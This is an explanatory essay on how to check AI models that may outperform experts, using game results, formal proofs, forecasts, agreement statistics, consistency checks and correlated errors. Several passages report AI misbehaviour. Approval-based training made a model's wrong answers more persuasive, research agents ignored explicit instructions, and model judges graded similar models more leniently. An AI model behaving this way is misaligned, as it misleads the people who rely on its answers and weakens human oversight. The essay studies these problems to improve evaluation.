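Physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought CORA's sources supported its wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more willing to see support in the sources. Relying on the citations was still reasonable overall, because on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supporting source and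 65.8% of the time when it did not.

Physicians who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice still sometimes abandoned it, but the record preserved their independent judgement. Developers who combine several physicians' answers into a label need that independence, because a shared AI assistant can lead them all to the same error. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, physicians were right 52% of the time before they saw its answer and 34% afterwards. If three physicians with those accuracies voted and their remaining errors were independent, the majority would be right about 53% of the time before the advice and 26% afterwards. Developers may find it increasingly hard to recruit physicians whose judgement AI has not influenced. The Decoder cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier.

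## Checks that do not rest on expert judgement

Experts who use AI every day may stop being independent of the models they judge, and models now outscore individual experts on several tests that experts wrote. Game results, proof checkers, events and experiments avoid both problems because they can test an output without relying on an expert's opinion. But each answers a narrower question than the one people usually care about, so people still have to judge the rest.

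### A Go move that professionals doubted

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, just above one of Lee's. Professionals had learned that this gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, could not tell whether the move was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance that a person would choose the move was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

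If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on professionals' grades for each move, the program would probably have learned to avoid this move. Instead, AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. The rules of Go determine the winner, so professional opinion could not distort that reward.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence about the quality of move 37. A game can last more than 200 moves, and a player can win despite a weak move. To test move 37 directly, someone would have to play many games from that position, half with the move and half with the best alternative. The players would need to be at least as strong as AlphaGo, so today they would have to be programs.

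A game's result can also expose a program's mistakes. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move 78, and AlphaGo replied badly and went on to lose. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% after that reply and fell sharply only around move 87. Anyone relying on the strongest available program instead of the human commentators would have had the wrong assessment for eight moves.

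### What a proof checker verifies

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a short paper and a Lean proof by its model Claude that settle the invariant subspace problem.

The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of the space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps each of its points inside it, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none.

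A proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows, by a fixed rule of logic, from axioms, definitions or earlier lines. It checks routine-looking steps as thoroughly as difficult ones, which human referees with limited time rarely manage. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt Claude's proof and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages, all of which accepted it. The proof draws on 55,855 definitions and results, rests on three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. As a control, the auditors withheld one of the axioms from one checker, which then correctly rejected the proof.

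The formal proof also settled a dispute between experts. In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming the opposite, that every such operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Enflo was an authority on the problem and had built a famous counterexample in the wider class of Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. A panel might reasonably have given that reputation some weight. The formal proof implies that both papers contain a mistake, unless Lean's logic or the proof's definitions are faulty. The three checkers were written separately, so they are unlikely to share a programming bug, but they all rely on that logic and those definitions.

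A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Here the statement is that some bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Changing a word or two can turn this into a different claim.

| Change to the formal statement | What it would then assert | Could a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out "infinite-dimensional" | Something trivial, since a one-dimensional space has no nontrivial subspaces at all | Yes |
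| Replace "Hilbert" with "Banach" | A result that Enflo and Charles Read published in the 1980s | Yes |
| Leave out "closed" | Something false | No |

The last claim is false because anyone can build a nontrivial invariant subspace by applying the operator repeatedly to a nonzero point and taking all finite linear combinations of that point and the results. In infinitely many dimensions, these combinations never fill the whole space, so the subspace is nontrivial.

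Go Check Yourself expanded each definition in the Lean statement until only terms from Lean's standard mathematical library remained, then compared the result with the problem as mathematicians know it. It also deleted the word "closed" and confirmed that the proof no longer worked. Comparing a statement with its intended meaning takes expertise, but it is much less work than refereeing because the statement is only a few lines long, while the Lean files total 3,753 lines.

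Machine checking saves more reading time when proofs are longer. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code without a written paper. A referee who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to read it. The hypothesis takes one line to state, given the definition of the zeta function.

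Formal checks can also test verdicts that experts reached long ago. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic puts at about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. The experts who had accepted that argument were right. This is weak evidence about ordinary refereeing, though, because few proofs have had so much scrutiny, and a referee had found a serious gap in Wiles's first version.

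Some answers can be checked by direct calculation, without a formal proof. The Jacobian conjecture held that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but cannot be reversed. Anyone with algebra software can confirm the condition by computing one determinant, and can show that a map is irreversible by finding two points that it sends to the same place.

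Experts still have to decide whether a theorem is worth proving and explain why it is true. For the invariant subspace problem, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of Claude's construction for human readers. A checker can help only with questions that someone can state formally. When mathematicians referee AI proofs written in ordinary language, as in First Proof, they also judge exposition and attribution, which checkers do not assess.

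### Forecasts and what happened next

Few questions outside mathematics have a formal statement, but some have a date when everyone will learn the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that forecast using AI models. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had found the bots 20.03 points behind (95% confidence interval 11.41 to 28.63).

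The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means that, on a typical question, the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, while a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.26% more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another test and reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

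Forecasts avoid two of the problems with GPQA's answer key. A model cannot have memorised the answer, because there was no answer when it made the forecast. A shared error also lowers the score of everyone who makes it. If all ten professionals give a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen, they all score badly on that question despite agreeing.

The main limitation is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast probability was accurate. Suppose certain events happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster always gives 60% while another always gives 70%. The first forecaster scores only 2.3 points more per question on average, and chance moves the result on each question by about 22 points. They would have to answer about 370 independent questions before the average gap reached twice its standard error. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus,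 so forecasters could tie despite small but real differences in skill.

People also have to word each question so that the outcome will be clear, and rule on the cases where it isn't. Many of the most important forecasts can't be checked now. A forecast for 2060 has to wait decades, and no one can ever observe the effects of a policy that a government chose not to adopt.

### Real and altered findings in neuroscience

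An experiment can serve as a check in the same way as an event, as long as the model has had no access to the result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test based on abstracts of recently published neuroscience papers. The task was to pick the original abstract from a pair. The other version had the same background and methods but different results. It might, for example, reverse which of two brain regions became more active.

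The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The language models, all now long out of date, averaged 81%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item's topic, human accuracy rose only to 66%. The researchers took as each model's answer the version whose wording it assigned a higher probability, so the models did not explain their choices.

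The neuroscientists' opinions did not determine which version counted as correct, so the test could in principle expose a misconception that all of them shared. People and models also struggled with different items. Item difficulty correlated at about 0.75 between models, but only about 0.15 between models and neuroscientists. A panel of several models would therefore share many errors, and including people would reduce that overlap.

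The answer key records what a laboratory reported, and some reported findings later fail to replicate. If the altered version is the true one, a model that picks it is marked wrong. Altered text may also read slightly less naturally than the original, which could help a model that picks the more probable wording. Luo and colleagues checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none, but this does not rule out clues in the edits. Repeating the experiments would give a better key but cost much more.

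### When virologists write the answers

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues released in 2025, looks like stronger evidence that models surpass experts. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory problems, such as why a cell culture has failed, and often include an image. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

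On this test, however, virologists wrote the answers and other virologists reviewed them. Nobody tested the recommended fixes in a laboratory. As with GPQA, a high score can therefore show that a model surpasses individual experts, but not that it surpasses their consensus.

The scoring also makes the virologists look worse than they were. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker earns credit only by judging every one as the key does. If a question has five statements and a virologist has an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the key on each, all five will match only 22% of the time. Under the same assumptions, o3's chance of agreeing on each statement would be 85%. That gap is still large, but it would mean that the virologists mostly agree with their colleagues and o3 agrees with them more often.

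For some of the questions, virologists could test both the answer in the key and the model's answer in the lab. This would be slow, and dangerous with some viruses. It would make most sense for questions on which strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

### Research that only people can grade

Open-ended research may have no later result to check against, so someone has to decide whether a finding is new, whether the experiments support it and whether it was worth the effort. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to find the best possible human graders. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the researchers who wrote the papers grade the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation.

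The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, adds that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend on exploration, how often to use AI review tools and how long the paper could be. Anyone could confirm those failures with a clock or a page count, but the authors still had to judge whether the research was any good.

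The authors were unusually well placed to judge the agent's work because they had worked on the question themselves. Their papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because they consider ordinary peer review overstretched and inconsistent. But people who have spent months on one approach may mark down a good study that takes another. Having the same authors grade a second human team's attempt at the same questions would have shown how readily they accept an unfamiliar approach. The results also cover only two papers, so they are a poor guide to how often agents fail.

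In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar divide between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). For the checkable tasks, the researchers estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The leading models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

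One of the hard-to-score tasks was to design an evaluation that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests that the best designs were close to usable. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody has an outside check for the quality of a philosophical argument, so "worse" presumably means that the models' scores were further from those of human judges.

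METR's staff acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had few judgement tasks and mostly estimated how long people would take on the new tasks.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Most of what people would like to ask an AI system has no outside check. One argument for trusting its answers anyway starts from its record on tasks that can be checked. A model that settles famous problems and forecasts as well as professionals has evidently learned to reason well, and it presumably uses the same knowledge and reasoning when it proposes a research direction or assesses an argument. Its record would then be a reason to trust it on uncheckable tasks too, perhaps more than experts whose record is worse.

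People trust instruments on similar grounds. Early astronomers could point a telescope at a distant tower, then walk over and check what it had shown. If the tower matched, they had some reason to believe what the telescope showed on the moon. People trust human experts this way too, as when a patient with a rare condition relies on a surgeon's record with common ones.

The inference works for the telescope because its lenses bend light in the same way whether or not anyone can walk to the object. But a model's training depends on whether anyone can check its answers. Developers can reward a model for being right when a program can verify the answer, but otherwise they usually have to reward it for winning approval. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more persuasive without making the model much more accurate. A model's success on checkable tasks may therefore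 come from a kind of training it never had on uncheckable ones. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

Some direct evidence suggests that models' time horizons are much shorter on real tasks than on METR's. Faisal reports calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated the time horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, to be about nine minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Employees' real tasks differ from METR's in many ways, including how much background an outsider would need, so the lack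 of a clear check probably explains only part of the gap.

Progress can still carry over despite a gap in level. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure and less clear feedback, but were improving on them at a similar rate. The rise in METR's ratings for evaluation design also suggests that progress carries over. On this evidence, success on checkable tasks is a fair sign that a model will get better at related uncheckable ones, but a poor estimate of how good it is at them now.

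Much of the evidence for the gap also comes from human graders. If an agent's research were better than its graders could appreciate, they might reject it, which would look like the agent's failure. This seems unlikely to explain the results so far, because graders can tell when an agent ignores a page limit, and METR's staff are the best judges of whether they can use an evaluation. But this explanation will become harder to dismiss as models become more capable.

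Random checks can justify trust in answers that nobody has checked. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, each of which someone could check at great expense. Auditors pick 300 at random and find every answer correct. If the model's error rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditors have good reason to trust most of the other 9,700 answers. This holds only if the model could not tell which answers they would pick. A question that nobody can check has no chance of being picked, so the result is evidence about it only if it resembles the questions in the sample.

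Researchers could measure how far success carries over to fields without outside checks by withholding those checks during training in a field that has them. For instance, they could train a model with outside checks in mathematics and programming but only on experts' approval in chemistry, then run the chemistry experiments and count how many of the answers experts approved were wrong. High accuracy would support trusting similar models in fields that have no check, though these may differ from chemistry in ways that matter. Low accuracy would undermine that trust, but would not by itself make experts the better guide, since the same experiments might show that the experts had been wrong just as often.

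## Estimating accuracy when no answer key can be trusted

Without an outside check or a reliable answer key, researchers can't count a model's correct answers, but they can measure how often the model agrees with each expert and how often the experts agree with one another. If the model's and experts' errors are all independent, these rates can show how accurate the model and each expert are, and even that the model is more accurate than the experts.

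### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose two experts judge whether each proof in a large collection is valid. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If two equally accurate experts independently judge whether proofs are valid and agree on 82% of them, each expert is right 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An accuracy of 10% would give the same agreement rate, so the calculation assumes that the experts do better than chance.

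A model then judges the same proofs, and its errors are independent of the experts'. If its accuracy is *m*, it agrees with each expert at the rate

0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.8*m*.

An agreement rate of 87.6% therefore means that the model is right 97% of the time, and this can be calculated without knowing which proofs are valid. The model agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other because it makes fewer errors than they do.

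Even a perfect model would agree with each of these experts only 90% of the time. If a model agreed with them 95% of the time, at least one assumption would have to be false, and the most likely explanation would be that the model repeats the experts' mistakes.

### Error rates for clinicians and medical tests

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when the patient's true condition is unknown. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Their model allows some raters to be better than others, and allows a rater to make some kinds of mistake more often than others. The calculation has four steps:

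1. Guess each patient's true category, for instance from the majority rating.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The guesses in this procedure are probabilities, so a patient can count as 70% likely to be fit. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note that the original method often estimates implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which their Bayesian version avoids.

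*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains how many raters such a method needs. With yes-or-no ratings, each rater has two unknown error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses. The share of patients with the disease is also unknown. Three raters leave seven unknowns, and their ratings supply seven independent numbers. Two raters leave five unknowns but supply only three numbers. The two-expert calculation above works only because it assumes that both experts have the same accuracy, whatever the true answer.

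Hui and Walter's (1980) method needs only two tests, each used in the same two populations. The six unknowns are four error rates and two disease rates, and each population supplies three numbers. One application compared two skin tests for tuberculosis. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists the assumptions: the disease must be more common in one population than the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent once the true disease status is fixed. In principle, two mathematicians could replace the tests and judge two collections of proofs, one with a higher share of valid proofs than the other. But if one collection is also harder, the mathematicians' error rates will differ between the two, and the method will give wrong answers.

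In Walter and Irwig's main example, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung's lining in X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. One can measure the radiologists' misses by treating the majority verdict as the truth, or estimate them from the pattern of agreement among the three radiologists' verdicts.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
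| Misses, estimated from the pattern of agreement | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

Treating the majority as the gold standard makes all three readers look better, because a miss shared by most of them isn't counted as an error. The estimates in the second row are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, and they assume that the readers make errors independently. They imply that about 91 men had the thickening and that all three readers missed it in only about two of them. If the readers tended to miss the same kind of case, the number missed by all three could be much higher.

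Reader 2 seems to be the worst of the three. But Walter and Irwig point out that the data are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes, which would make reader 2 look worse for disagreeing with them.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Now suppose that the two experts judging proofs have a common blind spot. Both are wrong on the same 10% of proofs, and on the rest each is independently right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. They agree on all the blind-spot proofs and on 82% of the others, or 83.8% overall. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 91%. These two experts agree more often than the original pair and look slightly more accurate, although they are wrong nearly twice as often.

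The effect on models is worse. The next table adds one model that shares the experts' blind spot and is right on 97% of the proofs outside it, and another that has no blind spot and is right on 97% of all proofs.

| | Agreement with each expert | Accuracy according to the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 83.8% | 91.1% | 81.0% |
| Model with the experts' blind spot | 88.8% | 97.2% | 87.3% |
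| Model without it | 79.1% | 85.4% | 97.0% |

The formula ranks the better model last, even though it is the best judge. Whenever the model is right about a blind-spot proof, it disagrees with both experts, which lowers its estimated accuracy.

The same problem arises with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

The formula can fail even when experts have no blind spot. Walter and Irwig observe that some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline, so clinicians tend to misdiagnose the same patients. Suppose two experts know the answer to half the questions and toss a coin for the rest. They are right 75% of the time and also agree 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. The hardest tasks probably often include some items that every specialist can settle and others on which all of them are close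 to guessing.

### Bounds that allow for some shared error

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that every item has a true label that nobody observes. They calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

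Two annotators must agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate puts an upper bound on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two annotators with accuracy *p* are then both right at least *p*² of the time, so *p*² can't exceed their agreement rate *A*, and *p* can't exceed √*A*. For the experts with the blind spot, the bound is √0.838, or 91.5%, which is well above their true accuracy of 81% but still correct. Their shared errors are consistent with the assumption because they make the experts tend to be right or wrong together.

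The lower bound on the model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote. This bound requires a second assumption, that where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. The model then gains no more points by repeating the annotators' mistakes than it loses by being right when they are wrong. If this holds, an ordinary benchmark score understates a model's accuracy. The model in the GPQA example that repeated 60% of the key's mistakes would violate this assumption.

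In the opening example with independent errors, the upper bound on the experts' accuracy is √0.82, or 90.6%. A model with 97% accuracy would agree with the majority of three of these experts 94.4% of the time, so the method would correctly rank it above the average expert.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on language tasks in which annotators either rated the sentiment of a text or decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The strict version of the upper bound counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which inflates the bound when there are few annotators. The approximate version leaves this out, but is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the annotators are equally accurate.

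| Task | Annotators per item | Upper bound on average annotator (strict) | Upper bound (approximate) | Best model's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two categories | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five categories | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Implication or contradiction | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two of the three tasks. After allowing for the limited number of test items, Xu and colleagues put their confidence at 99.99% for the implication task but only 62% for two-category sentiment. Both figures use the approximate bound and depend on the assumptions being true.

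Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions by generating pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, for which the true answer was known, and asking ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. When the majority named the wrong shape, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But these models had trained on computer-generated pictures, so they had little chance to learn the workers' mistakes. The language models had learned from human labels, so the second assumption is much less safe for them.

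An invented example shows how the method can fail. A large panel of experts is unanimous and right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. On the other 20%, each expert independently has a 40% chance of being right, so the majority is wrong. The average expert is therefore right 88% of the time, while a model that copies the majority is right 80% of the time. But the method gives a lower bound of 100% for the model's accuracy and an upper bound of 95% for the experts'. The model would therefore be classified as superhuman even though it is less accurate than the average expert.

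Even a correct "superhuman" result shows only that a model beats the average annotator, not that it beats a panel, and the annotators in these tasks were not domain experts.

### Other remedies and what they assume

With a fourth rater, researchers can test whether the raters' errors are independent. Four yes-or-no raters provide 15 numbers to estimate nine unknowns, so the data can contradict the assumption of independence. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimates accuracy from each group of three among four classifiers. Errors were only weakly correlated when the estimates were consistent, and strongly correlated when they conflicted. The test works best when some raters share more errors than others. If all four have the same blind spot, every group of three will give the same wrong estimate.

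A full comparison of the four raters' answers might show more unanimous verdicts than would be expected if the raters were independent. That wouldn't prove that they share errors, because easy questions also produce unanimous verdicts, and the answers alone don't show whether a unanimous verdict is right or wrong.

Researchers can also include shared errors in the statistical model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for four tests of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two tests measured the same biological process, so the model allowed their errors to be correlated with each other but treated them as independent of errors in the other two, which detected the infection in different ways. To do the same for experts, researchers would need to know which experts are likely to share errors and find others whose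 errors are likely to be independent of theirs. That may be possible in a field with rival schools of thought, but it is harder when everyone learned from the same textbooks.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true labels to check the assumptions, which is probably the best remedy where it is possible. For the experts with the blind spot, the formula predicts about nine errors in 100 proofs, but a formal check of 100 randomly chosen proofs would find about 19. However, the proofs that are easiest to formalise may not be the ones on which experts share errors, and in some fields true labels cannot be obtained.

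### Contradictory answers

Contradictions among a model's answers can also prove it wrong, without any comparison with experts. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) check whether a model's answers to related questions follow a known rule that the true answers must satisfy. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. A person needs to understand only the rule, which is often far easier than answering either question.

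Contradictions between a model's answers set a minimum for its error rate. Suppose a model answers pairs of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are always opposite, and it gives the same answer to both questions in 10% of pairs. One answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all its answers are wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and castling is impossible, so the score should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In another position, from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after the program's own recommended move, an inconsistency that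 even a novice could recognize as an error.

When the program searched eight times as much, these failures became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A method designed to find contradictions turned up as many as nine times more large ones than random sampling did, so random checks can make a strong model seem more reliable than it is.

The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long out of date. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

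| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a record or running total move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The better model was more consistent on all four rules, but only slightly on the most complicated one. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but those for reworded questions rose to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule to 68.6%. Improving one kind of consistency evidently doesn't always improve the others. Developers who train a model to pass known checks may therefore make those checks less informative without making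 the model more reliable.

Passing consistency checks doesn't show that a model is right. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule without using any information about the events. A model that has learned a field's shared misconception can also pass by applying it consistently. The checks are still useful for finding errors and for giving expert auditors a specific dispute to settle.

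*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies similar logic to several judges. It mentions that human experts agreed about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, which compares pairs of chatbot answers. If each comparison has one right answer, at least one of two experts is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed about 90%. Unlike the earlier formula, this limit doesn't require independent errors. But it is only an upper limit, because both experts could be wrong on any number of the comparisons where they agree.

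### Why several models do not restore independence

If experts share errors because they had the same training, a panel of models from different companies might seem more independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this idea. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

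κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This works like Cohen's kappa, but also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, so the models that developers would most want on a panel were the least independent of one another.

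Similarity also affected how models graded one another. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, and the bias was not limited to models from one company.

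*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger collection of models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models again had more errors in common.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of this trend. If a key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the researchers record a shared error. Stronger models would give the true answer more often, so the trend probably overstates how many real mistakes they share. Without a better key, it is hard to tell by how much.

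More recent studies express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten models at 3.51 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

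In forecasting, the overlap looks even greater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But some of this correlation would exist even without shared flaws, because every good forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two forecasters who always gave the true probabilities would have identical errors. The models' errors may therefore be more correlated than people's partly because the models' forecasts contain less random noise.

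Adding experts to a panel of models should reduce the overlap, as the neuroscience test suggested. But that advantage will shrink if developers train models on the same experts' labels, because the models can then learn the experts' blind spots.
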